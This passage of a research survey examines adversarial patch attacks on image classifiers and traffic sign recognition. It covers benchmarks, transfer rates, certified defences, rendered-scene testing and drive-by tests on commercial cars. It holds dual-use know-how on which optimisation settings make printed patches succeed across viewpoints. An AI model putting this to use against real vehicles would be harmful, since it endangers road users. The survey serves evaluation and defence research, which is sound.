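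The benchmark keeps the patch, the images and the placement the same for every classifier, which no physical trial described so far has done on this scale. It doesn't include a printer, a camera or a real surface, so its success rates may not hold for photographs of printed patches. The patches also never change size or colour, or tilt away from the viewer. Pintor and colleagues call them "readily applicable in the physical world" because they tolerate rotation and shifts, but report no test of a printed patch.

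### Newer networks, noise and position

*The Unseen Adversaries* (Kumar and Agarwal, 2026) tested ten classifiers on 5,000 images from ImageNet100, a subset of ImageNet, with the same ten patches pasted in. Two are transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-Tiny, which divide an image into tiles and learn which tiles to combine. The other eight are convolutional networks, which build their answer from small neighbourhoods of pixels. The paper also repeated the test with three kinds of digital noise added to the patched images. Its reported success rate must be targeted, since it is far below the error rate for most of the networks.

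| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with patch | Targeted ASR | Targeted ASR with noise added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (used to optimise the patches) | 76.1% | 29.8% | 46.1% | 77.2–78.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 82.7% | 60.9% | 7.0% | 27.7–30.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 76.5% | 47.4% | 10.9% | 30.7–31.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.1% | 82.7% | 0.7% | 4.1–5.7% |
| Swin-Tiny | 85.7% | 83.7% | 0.7% | 8.7–10.8% |

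The patches lowered the transformers' accuracy by only two or three points. This could mean that transformers resist patches, or equally that these patches suit convolutional networks, because all three networks used to make them are convolutional. Testing patches optimised on transformers against both kinds of network would help to separate the two explanations.

With noise added, accuracy fell much further, to between 12.5% and 19.7% on ResNet-50. Kumar and Agarwal conclude that noise strengthens the patches. The fall in accuracy is weak evidence for this, since they report no results for noise without a patch. The rise in targeted ASR is stronger evidence, because noise alone would rarely produce the attacker's chosen label out of so many. In the tests by Kurakin and colleagues, noise undid many of the subtle whole-image changes. A patch has strong contrasts that probably survive noise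 better than the object's features do.

Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, studied the effect of position by moving ImageNet-Patch patches across each image in two-pixel steps and recording the predicted label at each position. They report a conditional untargeted ASR. On ResNet-50, three of the patches succeeded in 32% to 39% of images when placed at random. Using the best position in each image raised the rate to 84% and 94% for the two patches with published figures.

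The higher figures count an attack as successful if any of thousands of attempts on an image changes its label. Even 10 × 10 pixel versions of the patches, covering 0.2% of the image, changed the label in at least one position in 69% to 71% of images. Kimhi and colleagues did not repeat the test with a plain grey square, so some of these successes may come from hiding a small detail of an object that the network barely recognised.

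The results also vary with the choice of patch. With patches placed at random, adversarial training lowered the success rate on ResNet-50 from 39% to 36% for the "plate" patch and from 33% to 21% for the "typewriter keyboard" patch. The 50,000 files of ImageNet-Patch therefore give a precise average for its ten patches, but a much rougher estimate for patches in general.

### Why transfer rates understate the threat

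ImageNet-Patch measures a transfer attack on every classifier except the three used to make the patches. A white-box attacker would instead optimise a new patch on the classifier being attacked. They could start from the transferred patch and keep it if they found nothing better. Given enough computing time, the white-box success rate on any one classifier should therefore be at least as high as the transfer rate.

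The patches reached their target label far more often on the three source networks (25.6% to 61.0% of images) than on the twelve others with published figures (0.3% to 10.6%). Even the rates on the source networks are probably well below what a white-box attacker could achieve, because each patch is a compromise between three networks, has to work in any image, and is placed at random. An attacker with access to one network could fit the pattern and its position to one scene, and Kimhi and colleagues' results suggest that position alone makes a large difference.

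Pintor and colleagues therefore describe their benchmark as a quick first check, and say that attacking each model directly would be more accurate. A high transfer rate is good evidence that a classifier is vulnerable, but a low rate may only mean that the classifier differs from the networks used to make the patches.

### Which images count in a transfer rate

Transfer studies also disagree about the denominator. In a doctoral thesis, *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny counts only images that both models label correctly when clean and on which the attack fools the source model. The transfer rate is the share of those images on which it also fools the victim model. Some earlier work divides by all images instead. If $B$ means that both models are right on the clean image, $S$ that the attack fools the source model and $V$ that it fools the victim model, the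 two rates are related by

$$P(B\cap S\cap V)=P(V\mid B\cap S)\times P(B\cap S)$$

The rate over all images, on the left, therefore also depends on how accurate the two models are and how well the attack works on the source model. Attacks can rank differently under the two rates, as an invented example shows.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Both models correct when clean | 800 | 800 |
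| Of these, source model fooled | 400 | 720 |
| Of these, victim model fooled too | 120 | 180 |
| Transfer rate among images that fooled the source | 30% | 25% |
| Transfer rate among all images | 12% | 18% |

A larger share of attack A's successes transfer to other models, but attack B succeeds more often on the original model. Someone studying why attacks transfer needs the conditional rate. For example, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny found that limiting how much a network's layers can amplify a change in the input made single networks harder to fool but increased transfer between them. A rate over all images would have combined these two opposite effects.

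An attacker cares more about how many images fool the victim in total, and both rates leave out images that fool the victim but not the source model. If attack A also fools the victim on 80 such images and attack B on none, A succeeds on 200 images and B on 180. ImageNet-Patch avoids the problem by counting every image, whether or not the patch fools the source models on it. With three source models, a conditional rate would also have to specify whether the patch must fool one of them or all three.

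### Where the wrong labels land

An untargeted attack on ImageNet may succeed by causing only a small mistake. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, examined the wrong labels that transferred attacks produce. They took 19,025 images that seven networks all labelled correctly and used two common attack methods to make slight changes across each whole image. They collected 289,244 cases in which the altered image fooled another network.

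In 71.1% of these cases, the wrong label was already among the victim network's five highest-scoring labels for the clean image. (A count in the paper's text gives 74.6% instead.) Ozbulak and colleagues also used ImageNet's class hierarchy to measure how often the new label stayed within the same family. The last column below gives the share that would stay within the family if wrong labels were chosen at random from the other 999 classes.

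| Family | Classes | Wrong labels within the family | If labels fell at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and their relatives | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Motor vehicles | 22 | 47.2% | 2.1% |
| Cats | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| Weapons | 7 | 16.4% | 0.6% |

Misclassifications are more likely to stay within a family when the family is large, but size explains only a small part of the pattern for dogs or cats. Dogs and their relatives also account for 18% of successful attacks, although they appear in only 13% of the images. A test set with many dogs will therefore tend to give a higher untargeted ASR, largely because models confuse one breed with another.

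Two attacks with the same untargeted ASR can therefore do very different amounts of harm. Making a classifier mistake one terrier breed for another matters less than making it mistake a dog for a vehicle. Ozbulak and colleagues call many of the close errors plausible misclassifications rather than adversarial successes. That seems right for dog breeds but too lenient in general. In the outdoor shadow test by Zhong and colleagues, nearly every frame of a Speed Limit 25 sign was classified as Speed Limit 35, which is the wrong speed even though the classes are closely related.

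The 71.1% applies to faint changes across the whole image. Patches may behave differently, since a patch covers only part of the scene and pushes the classifier towards a specific target label. On MobileNet, ImageNet-Patch lowered accuracy by 19.6 points but produced the target label in only 1.7% of images. Most of the new errors must therefore have been other labels, and Pintor and colleagues do not report which.

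### Certified and measured accuracy

A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every patch up to a given size, not just the patches tried in a benchmark. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested one such defence, PatchCleanser, on 2,000 GTSRB images.

The defence hides parts of the picture behind square masks. Saxena and colleagues allowed the attacker one square patch covering 2.4% of the pixels, and used 36 overlapping masks, arranged so that at least one covers the whole patch wherever it is. The classifier labels the picture with each mask in turn. If all 36 labels agree, the defence outputs that label. Otherwise, it tries adding each second mask to the masked pictures whose labels differ from the majority, and accepts a minority label only if it stays the same whichever second mask is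 added. If no minority label passes, the defence outputs the majority label.

To certify an image, a program applies all 666 single masks and pairs of masks to the clean image and checks that the classifier gives the correct label every time. If it does, no allowed patch can change the output. When a mask covers the patch, the attacked image is identical to the clean image under the same mask, so the classifier labels it correctly, even with any second mask added. A wrong minority label fails the second-mask check because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the correct label. If the wrong label has the majority, the correct label passes the check as the minority label.

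With ordinary training, almost no sign met this condition. A mask over the centre can hide the digits on a speed limit sign, and without them 30, 50 and 80 look the same. Saxena and colleagues therefore trained the classifiers on pictures with pairs of these masks applied, and left the defence unchanged. They tested a small network and a ResNet-50.

| Classifier and training | Clean, with defence | Certified | Patched, no defence | Patched, with defence |
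|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary | 93.8% | 1.7% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Small network, with masks | 93.2% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50, with masks | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

For the patched columns, the team optimised a new patch for each image, at a random position, in 100 steps. With ordinary training, the classifier did slightly worse under attack with the defence than without it, because it misread so many masked signs.

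Certified accuracy is the share of images for which the proof works. Measured accuracy is the share that the defended classifier labelled correctly under the one patch tried on each image. The accuracy against the worst possible patch lies between them:

$$\text{certified}\;\le\;\text{worst case}\;\le\;\text{measured}$$

Worst-case accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy against the tested patch, because a sign without a certificate may still be classified correctly under every patch, and a better patch may cause more errors than the one tested. For the ResNet-50, this range is 4.8% to 74.6% with ordinary training and 60.0% to 85.7% with masks. The ranges overlap, so they don't prove that training with masks improves worst-case accuracy, but the large rise in certified accuracy makes it likely.

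The upper limits are probably generous, because Saxena and colleagues optimised the patches against the bare classifier, and an attacker who took the masks into account might do better. The certificates apply only to particular image files with one small square patch and every other pixel unchanged. They would not apply to the two bars in the road sign trial by MohajerAnsari and colleagues, which covered about 19% of the sign, or to a shadow across the sign.

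### Computing budgets and faulty code

Accuracy measured under a weak attack is a poor measure of robustness, and two programs written to run the same attack can perform very differently. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 digital attacks on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet classifiers. These attacks make limited changes to an image rather than adding a patch, but patch attacks rely on the same kind of optimisation.

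Every implementation had the same budget of 2,000 passes through the network for each image, including both the passes that compute a label and those that compute how to change the image. Counting steps would be less fair, because some attacks use more passes per step than others, and some restart several times. For each image, the benchmark records the smallest change that fooled the classifier. It scores an attack by how close its changes are in size to the smallest found by any attack. An attack that always matches the best scores 100%.

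In one test on CIFAR-10, the original code of an attack called APGD scored 90.9%, while the version in ART, a widely available library, scored about 26%. ART's version runs from five random starting points by default instead of one, so it used up its budget before it could look for smaller changes. The problem was more a poor match between settings and budget than an error in the code, and a larger budget might have narrowed the gap. The attack success rates barely showed the difference, at 100% and 98.8% with no limit on the size of the change.

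The original code is not always the better choice. In one ImageNet test it scored 36.2%, against 95.9% for a version in another library that maximises a different measure of error by default. Cinà and colleagues also found five programming errors, including one that crashes an attack if it has not fooled the classifier on every image at the start. One implementation fooled the classifiers on only 38% of images with no limit on how much it could change them, although such an attack should nearly always succeed.

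In a later summary, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), Cinà, Pintor and colleagues warn that a weak or faulty attack can make a classifier look robust when a better attack would easily fool it. Weak or faulty versions of earlier attacks can also make a new attack look like an improvement, which may explain part of the mirror attack's lead in the comparison by Wang and colleagues. ImageNet-Patch is less prone to this problem because all its users download the same ten finished patches, but this also means it can compare only classifiers, not attacks.

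## Rendered scenes checked against real photographs

ImageNet-Patch does not simulate how a printed patch tilts away from the camera or shrinks as the camera moves back. AdvScene, a test method published in May 2026, includes these effects without requiring new photographs for each patch. It rebuilds a real scene as a 3D computer model, attaches a patch to an object in the model and renders the result from many camera positions. Its developers also printed and photographed seven patches, so their results show how well renders and pasted-in patches each predict physical ASR.

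### Building the scene and attaching the patch

AdvScene builds its 3D model from ordinary photographs of a static scene, using a technique from *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (2023). A program first estimates where the camera was for each photograph. It then represents the scene as a large number of soft-edged blobs, called Gaussians. Each has a position, a shape, an opacity and a colour that can vary with the viewing direction. The program adjusts these properties until its renders resemble the photographs. It can then render the scene from new camera positions.

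A test with AdvScene has four steps.

1. The team photographs the scene without a patch, and the program builds the model.
2. The team picks one photograph, called the anchor view, and optimises a patch for the object in it. The optimisation normally uses EOT, but it starts from this one position only.
3. A program attaches the patch to the object in the model. The patch stays fixed from here on.
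4. The program renders the scene with and without the patch from many positions, and the victim model labels every render.

The third step is the difficult one because the attacked picture shows the patch from only one direction. A patch that floats a little in front of a sign could look right from the anchor position and wrong from everywhere else. The program therefore fits a flat plane to the front of the object, places new Gaussians on it and lets them move only slightly. It can recolour but not move the original Gaussians underneath. It also compares renders from other positions with the clean scene and penalises any change outside the patch. When the developers switched off the rule that ties the new Gaussians to the surface, the anchor view matched the intended pattern slightly better but depth errors in other views grew, so a good match from the anchor position is weak evidence that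 the patch is in the right place.

The purpose of all this is to find the patch's operational envelope, the set of viewing conditions in which it works. To map it, one sorts the views into condition bins by distance, angle or some other factor, and calculates an ASR for each bin. A sharp boundary also needs a threshold. If $B$ is a condition bin and $\tau$ the lowest ASR that counts as working, the envelope is

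$$E_\tau=\{B:\text{ASR}(B)\ge\tau\}$$

Two patches with the same overall ASR can have very different envelopes. One might work half the time from every position, while the other always works up close and never from farther away.

### Seven objects, photographed and rendered

For the validation, the developers used seven scenes and attacked a single object in each. Three of the objects were road signs (stop, slow and speed limit), and the others were a book, a binder, a laptop and an envelope. Each scene had about 305 images on average. The attack was targeted, and it was white-box because the developers optimised the patches on the victim model itself, a vision transformer.

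They printed each patch, attached it to the real object and photographed it from various positions. For each photograph, they estimated the camera position and rendered the 3D model from there, so every photograph had a matching render. They also made a third version to represent the usual pasted-patch test. For this version, a program adjusted the flat patch to suit the view and pasted it onto a render of the clean scene from the same position. The patch and background are the same as in the AdvScene render, but the patch is not part of the 3D model.

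The table shows the targeted ASR for each condition bin. An angle near 0° is a frontal view.

| Distance | Angle | Photographs | Pasted patch | AdvScene render |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 57.66% | 31.71% |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 44.47% | 63.74% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 47.19% | 53.40% |
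| 1–3 m | 45° or more | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
| 3 m or more | Under 15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
| 3 m or more | 15–45° | 20.24% | 8.33% | 34.79% |
| All | All | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

In the third row, which covers views within 1 m and at steep angles, the pasted patches produced the target label in about 60% of views. The printed patches almost never produced it, and the AdvScene renders never did. The developers say this is because a pasted patch keeps too much of its frontal appearance, which a patch on a real surface loses when viewed from the side.

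### How errors cancel in the average

Relative to photographs, pasted patches overstated the ASR by 27 and 60 points in the two close bins at 15° or more, and understated it by 2 to 16 points in the other six. These errors mostly cancel in the overall ASR (bottom row), which is 6.5 points too high. The mean absolute error across the bins, weighted equally, is 19 points for pasted patches and 6 for AdvScene renders.

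The AdvScene average benefits from cancellation too. Its developers report 99.30% "consistency" with the photographs, defined as

$$\text{consistency}=1-\lvert \text{ASR}_{\text{render}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{photograph}}\rvert$$

That is an overall error of only 0.7 points, although the renders were 15 and 17 points too high in the two bins beyond 3 m. The renders were no more than 5.3 points too low in any bin. An overall error of 0.7 is therefore possible only if at most about 30% of the photographs came from beyond 3 m, assuming that the eight bins cover them all. A trial with more distant views would have given a larger overall error for the same model.

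Consistency also compares success rates rather than individual pictures. If the patch worked in 50 of 100 photographs, and only in the renders of the other 50, consistency would be 100% even though every render predicted the wrong result. Comparing the rates bin by bin makes this less likely. Publishing the share of photograph-render pairs that agree would be better still, and would need no extra photography.

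Pasting errors matter even more to someone who wants to know where a patch is dangerous. If a patch counts as "working" when its ASR is at least 50%, the envelope measured from the photographs has three bins: frontal views within 1 m, frontal views from 1 to 3 m, and steep views from 1 to 3 m. The AdvScene renders include the same three bins, plus one that was one percentage point below the threshold in the photographs. The pasted patches wrongly include two of the three bins within 1 m and omit frontal views from 1 to 3 m.

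One cannot simply subtract a few points from every pasted-patch result either, because the direction of the error varies between studies as well. For the object detectors tested by Biton and colleagues, digital patches did more harm than printed ones. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, compared two digital tests on traffic sign detectors, a simple one and a more realistic one. The simple test puts patches on drawings of signs, which it pastes into photographs. In the realistic one, a program fits the patch to a real sign in a street photograph, matching the sign's tilt and brightness. On three ordinary detectors, the smallest patch had an ASR of 57% to 89% in the simple test and 28% to 39% in the realistic one. (Part of this gap may come from the patches themselves, because the team optimised a separate set for each test.)

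### Steep angles do not always stop the attack

In the AdvScene table, these patches had their highest physical ASR, 66.89%, in steep views from 1 to 3 m (sixth row). The renders and pasted patches also did fairly well there. The patches can therefore still work when the camera moves to the side, although the first three rows suggest otherwise.

It is hard to think of an optical reason why a patch should fail at a steep angle from 80 cm but work best at the same angle from two metres. More likely, the bins contain different mixes of scenes. A book or an envelope is easy to photograph from close up, whereas a road sign is larger and may have more pictures from farther away. If the close, steep photographs mostly show objects on which the patch was weak, the 0.19% reflects those objects as much as the angle. The published table does not break the bins down by object, so this remains a guess.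 It also does not give the number of photographs in each bin, so readers cannot calculate confidence intervals for the individual rates.

Other physical trials suggest that a steep angle usually weakens a patch without making it useless. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), printed patches on a cut-out could still work at extreme angles, where they appear warped and much smaller. The art stickers in the RP2 trial produced the target label from 5 feet at every angle up to 60°. Small angles may make little difference. The edge patches by Ji and colleagues had a similar ASR straight ahead and at 15° to either side.

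Distance has a more regular effect, although it also depends on the object. Ji and colleagues found that the ASR fell as the phone moved from 0.5 to 1.5 metres, which they suspect was partly due to their small A4 prints. In the AdvScene photographs, the ASR for frontal views fell by less than two points between the first distance range and the second, then by 36 points beyond 3 metres. The effect presumably depends on how many pixels the patch fills, so a distance in metres is hard to interpret without the patch's size and the camera's zoom.

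Hingun and colleagues show how the size of a sign can affect ASR. They put a 10-by-10-inch patch on two kinds of diamond-shaped sign. On one of their detectors, the ASR was 89.1% for the small signs (assumed to be 60 cm wide) and 6.1% for the large ones (91.5 cm). The signs differ in more than size, but the same patch covers a smaller share of a large sign.

### The same patches from different camera positions

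The AdvScene table can also show how far an overall ASR depends on where a team puts its camera. Let $w_B$ be the share of a study's photographs that fall into condition bin $B$. Then

$$\text{ASR}=\sum_B w_B\,\text{ASR}(B),\qquad \sum_B w_B=1$$

The attack and the victim model determine the ASR in each bin, but the team chooses what share of its photographs falls in each bin. A team that photographed the seven objects only from the front and within 1 m would report an ASR of about 63%. A second team that used the same prints and the same network, but took its frontal photographs from beyond 3 m, would report about 25%. Both measurements would be correct, but a reader who saw only the two totals could easily conclude that one attack was more than twice as good as the other, or that one classifier was much more robust.

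The next table applies the same calculation to some other plausible choices.

| Camera positions | Photographs | Pasted patch | AdvScene render |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal, under 1 m | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m, equal numbers in the three angle ranges | 31.0% | 55.8% | 30.1% |
| 1–3 m, equal numbers in the three angle ranges | 58.9% | 49.1% | 59.6% |
| Frontal, 3 m or more | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
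| Equal numbers in all eight bins | 39.3% | 42.1% | 43.2% |
| The positions actually used | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

With equal numbers in all eight bins, the overall rate for pasted patches is about a point closer to the photographs' rate than AdvScene's is, even though the errors for pasted patches within the bins are three times as large on average. An overall rate can therefore be a poor guide to which of two simulations is more accurate.

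These figures are calculated from the published bins, and a new trial would match them only if it had the same mix of objects in each bin. If the bins contain different objects, part of the difference between 63% and 25% comes from the objects rather than the distance, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of distance. Comparing published rates is hardly easier, since two teams usually choose different objects as well as different camera positions.

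If two studies publish their ASR by condition bin, a reader can also apply the same shares to both and compare the results. The shares could come from how often a car or a security camera sees an object from each position. Both studies need photographs in every bin used, because the shares can't be used to estimate the ASR at 20 metres if nobody took photographs from that distance.

### Which viewing factors matter most

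After the validation, the developers used renders alone for a larger test. They took 59 scenes from CO3D, which Reizenstein, Shapovalov and colleagues introduced in *Common Objects in 3D* (2021). CO3D contains 1.5 million frames from nearly 19,000 videos of everyday objects. The developers attacked one vision transformer, ViT-B/16, and two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt. By default, the patch covered 20% of the object.

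The team varied nine factors. Three are camera rotations (left or right, up or down, and around its line of sight), and two are the camera's position around the object (sideways and in height). The other four are the camera's distance, its zoom, and horizontal and vertical shifts of the image. The program rendered three slightly different versions at each of 91 values per factor, for a total of 2,457 renders per scene with the patch and 2,457 without it.

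For targeted attacks, the ASR was highest near the anchor view and fell sharply as the camera moved away. Turning the camera, moving it around the object, backing away, zooming out and shifting the object towards the edge of the picture all reduced the ASR. Rolling the camera had much less effect, probably because this rotates the patch in the picture without changing its size or shape. Zooming in helped the attack at first, but then the benefit levelled off or the picture lost too much of the surroundings.

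Untargeted attacks worked over a wider range of views than targeted ones, although their attack gain also fell at large angles and distances. This difference fits the results for the turtle and the baseball. Away from the anchor view, a patch can apparently still interfere with classification when it no longer produces the chosen label.

The results are plotted as curves, with no table of rates, so the shape of the envelope is clearer than its exact size. The team varied one factor at a time, so the curves also do not show what happens when the camera is both far away and off to one side, as it often is on a road. The renders, though very numerous, come from only 59 scenes.

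The team also tested driving scenes, but only with object detectors. In these scenes, the effect of moving the camera depended on the direction. A car sees a roadside sign from one side of the road, so the anchor view was already at an angle, and a step to the left could make the sign more oblique while a step to the right made it less so. Physical tests on signs probably have the same asymmetry, and grouping results only by the size of the angle would hide it.

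### What widens the envelope

The developers also varied how they optimised the patches, using targeted attacks on the CO3D scenes, to see which choices make a patch work from more positions. The range of views in EOT had by far the largest effect.

| EOT setting | Rotation, up to | Change of size | Effect on the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | Almost no success over the range of views |
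| Weak | 5° | 0.95 to 1.05 times | Slightly better |
| Strong (the default) | 20° | 0.7 to 1.25 times | Much wider |
| Very strong | 30° | 0.6 to 1.4 times | No consistent gain over strong |

The stronger settings also averaged over more views in each step and included larger changes in colour and blur, so the table does not show the effect of rotation and size alone. A second comparison tested the kinds of change separately. Geometric changes alone, such as rotation, shifts and perspective, gave nearly the full benefit when the camera moved to the side. With blur, noise and compression alone, the patch hardly worked from any position. The full mixture held up better than geometric changes alone when the distance changed.

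A paper that mentions EOT but omits the ranges therefore leaves out one of the main reasons for its ASR.

Larger patches raised the ASR but still failed at long distances and steep angles, and patch shape (round or square) made little difference. Penalising visible contrast between neighbouring pixels helped slightly, limiting the overall strength of the pattern changed little, and the non-printability score had no clear effect. Any benefit from that score would appear only in printed patches, so the renders can't be used to test it. In the renders, restricting the colours this way did not weaken the patches much.

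The developers also moved patches between scenes, for example by optimising a patch for a book in one scene and attaching it to books in others. The ASR fell almost to the rate at which the target label appears without a patch. The patches in ImageNet-Patch, which were made from several images at once, transferred better. A patch's high ASR in the scene it was made for is therefore no reason to expect a high ASR in other scenes, even on the same kind of object.

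### Long distances, other classifiers and changing light

The renders are least reliable at long range, where the ASR for frontal views was 42.2% in the renders and 24.7% in the photographs. The developers think this is because the object fills few pixels, so small errors in the model or in the estimated camera position matter more. They therefore base their main conclusions on near and medium distances. In the CO3D test, however, they express distance as a multiple of the anchor distance, so it is hard to tell which of those renders fall within the 3 m where the photographs support them.

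The validation covers only targeted attacks on one vision transformer, so the renders remain unchecked for ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, and for untargeted attacks on any network. A network that relies more on fine texture might react differently to small flaws in a render, so the comparison between the three classifiers needs more caution than the results for the transformer. The method is also limited to flat patches on stationary objects. It does not apply to the 3D-printed turtle, clothing that folds or patterns that change over time, and the renders include no motion blur from a passing car.

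Perhaps the most important omission is lighting. A scene model built from photographs taken on one afternoon shows that afternoon's light from every position. Hingun and colleagues found that matching the patch's brightness to the sign affected their results more than matching its tilt. Without the brightness adjustment, the ASR rose by 23 points on one detector and by 14 on another. They checked their rendering against 44 pairs of real photographs, each pair taken with and without a printed patch. They compared the positions of the patch's corners and its pixel values, but did not test whether a detector makes the same mistakes on rendered patches as on real ones. AdvScene adds that comparison for viewpoint.

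In the GRAPHITE trial, one set of stickers worked in over half of the indoor photographs and in none of the outdoor ones. An AdvScene model built from indoor photographs could have matched the indoor rate at every distance and angle and still missed the failure in sunlight. To detect that failure, the team would have to photograph the printed patch in both kinds of light, or simulate changing light in the renders and check the results against photographs too.

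## Tests of commercial traffic sign systems

Many new cars use a front-facing camera to recognize traffic signs and show them on the dashboard. Unlike the classifiers in the earlier field trials, these systems must find the sign in the image before labeling it, and they combine many frames into one message to the driver. Outside researchers can't access the models, so they put an altered sign beside the road, drive past it and record how the car responds. Only a few teams have done this, but their tests are the most direct evidence on whether attack success rates measured on research models predict what happens in a production car.

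### Speed limit signs on a test track

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues in Harman International's automotive security unit claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign recognition system. They aimed to alter a speed limit sign so that a car, which they did not name, would report a different limit.

The team could not optimise the signs on the car's own model, so they used classifiers they had trained on the speed limit signs in GTSRB. At first they expected fewer than 5% of these signs to work on the car. To avoid printing hundreds of signs, they showed about 1,500 candidates on a television screen and photographed it from 7 to 15 metres away, at various angles. They then labelled the photographs with a classifier of a different design and calculated a conditional untargeted ASR for each candidate. About 100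 candidates scored above 90%, and the team chose by hand which of these to print at full size.

Researchers placed printed, altered signs among clean ones around a test track in the Negev desert and drove several laps at 30 to 70 km/h. They read the system's output from the car's internal data network. About 40% of the altered signs fooled the car, and those signs did so on almost every lap.

The 40% is a share of signs, so it isn't comparable with success rates that count photographs or frames. It also applies only to signs that had already passed a demanding test. At most about 40 of the printed signs succeeded, which is less than 3% of the 1,500 candidates, although some unprinted candidates might also have worked. The 40% figure is relevant to an attacker who can easily screen candidates, but it is far too high for one who optimises a single sign and puts it up untested. Morgulis and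 colleagues don't give exact numbers of signs or laps, so readers cannot calculate a confidence interval.

### Four cars on a rooftop

A team at the University of California, Irvine, tested more cars and more attacks in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024). They borrowed or rented four of these five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. They report results by car number without naming the models, and do not say which of the five they left out. Car 1 recognises only stop signs, Cars 3 and 4 recognise only speed limit signs, and Car 2 recognises both, so there were five functions to test.

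All the attacks in the main test were hiding attacks, in which stickers on a real sign are meant to stop the car from recognising it. The team chose SIB, FTE and a version of RP2 for object detectors, all of which had already transferred to other models in physical tests. None had public code, so the team rebuilt them with advice from the original researchers. On the original victim models, the rebuilt RP2 and FTE came within three points of their published success rates, and the rebuilt SIB did better than the original (84.5% against 60.5%). The team then optimised each attack on two research detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. They tested the resulting six sets of stickers on five functions, driving each of the 30 combinations three times.

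The drives took place on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons, at 5 miles per hour, starting about 50 metres from the sign. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the correct sign when the driver needed it. That meant before the car passed a stop sign, but as it passed a speed limit sign, because these cars show a new limit only once they reach the sign.

| Function | Clean sign displayed | RP2 succeeded | SIB succeeded | FTE succeeded |
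|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop | 3 of 3 drives | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Car 2, stop | 3 of 3 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Car 2, speed limit | 3 of 3 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Car 3, speed limit | 3 of 3 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Car 4, speed limit | 3 of 3 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| All | 15 of 15 | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Transfer rate in the original paper | – | 18.9% | 46.1% | 89.8% |

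RP2 optimised on Faster R-CNN and SIB optimised on YOLO v5 both worked on every drive against the stop sign function of Car 2. The other 28 combinations never worked. A reader could therefore cite this study for a success rate of 100% for those two combinations or 6.7% across all 30. FTE failed on all 30 drives, although in its original paper it had the highest transfer rate and fooled an unnamed commercial car.

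The team says that it cannot calculate statistical significance for a single combination because all three drives gave the same result. Exact confidence intervals can still be calculated, but they are very wide. Three successes in three drives are compatible with a true rate as low as 29%, and three failures with a rate as high as 71%. The team also estimates that its results apply to at least a third of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate includes all sales by the five brands on the list, although the team tested only four cars, each from a different brand. Other models from the same brand may have different cameras or software.

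The results from the test track and the rooftop are hard to compare because the two teams count a missing display in opposite ways.

| Reaction of the car | Test track (2019) | Rooftop (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct sign | Failure | Failure |
| The attacker's target label | Success | Success |
| No sign | Failure | Success |
| System freezes for about a minute | Success | Success, if the sign is not displayed |

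Each choice suits its attack. Morgulis and colleagues wanted the car to report a wrong speed limit, and they regard ignoring a suspicious sign as a valid response. A hiding attack aims only to make the car ignore the sign. The freezes on the test track surprised the researchers, who could not find the cause without access to the system.

### Sign memory

While testing the four cars, the Irvine team noticed that a sign could stay on the display after it had left the camera's view. To investigate, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign and waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds. They then drove past the place where the sign had been.

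Cars 2, 3 and 4 responded as if the sign were still there in all three runs of every setting. A stop sign stayed on the display until the car passed the sign's position, and a speed limit appeared as the car reached it. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections from one frame to the next, typically drops an object within three seconds. These cars seem to store the sign's type and position and delete this record only after passing that position. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* calls this "spatial memorization" and suggests that it is a major reason for the attacks' low success rate.

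If the car remembers signs it has detected, a hiding attack has to work during the entire approach. If the stickers fail for one second at 40 metres, the car stores the sign and displays it correctly, even if the stickers work in every later frame.

The results on the cars only partly support this explanation. Car 1 showed no sign memory, yet every attack on it failed, and both successful combinations were against a function that has memory. The scoring could have had a similar effect on Car 1 if a brief display before the car reached the stop sign was enough to count as a failed attack. But it is just as possible that the stickers didn't transfer to the model in Car 1, and the same may be true of Cars 3 and 4.

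### From frames to a whole approach

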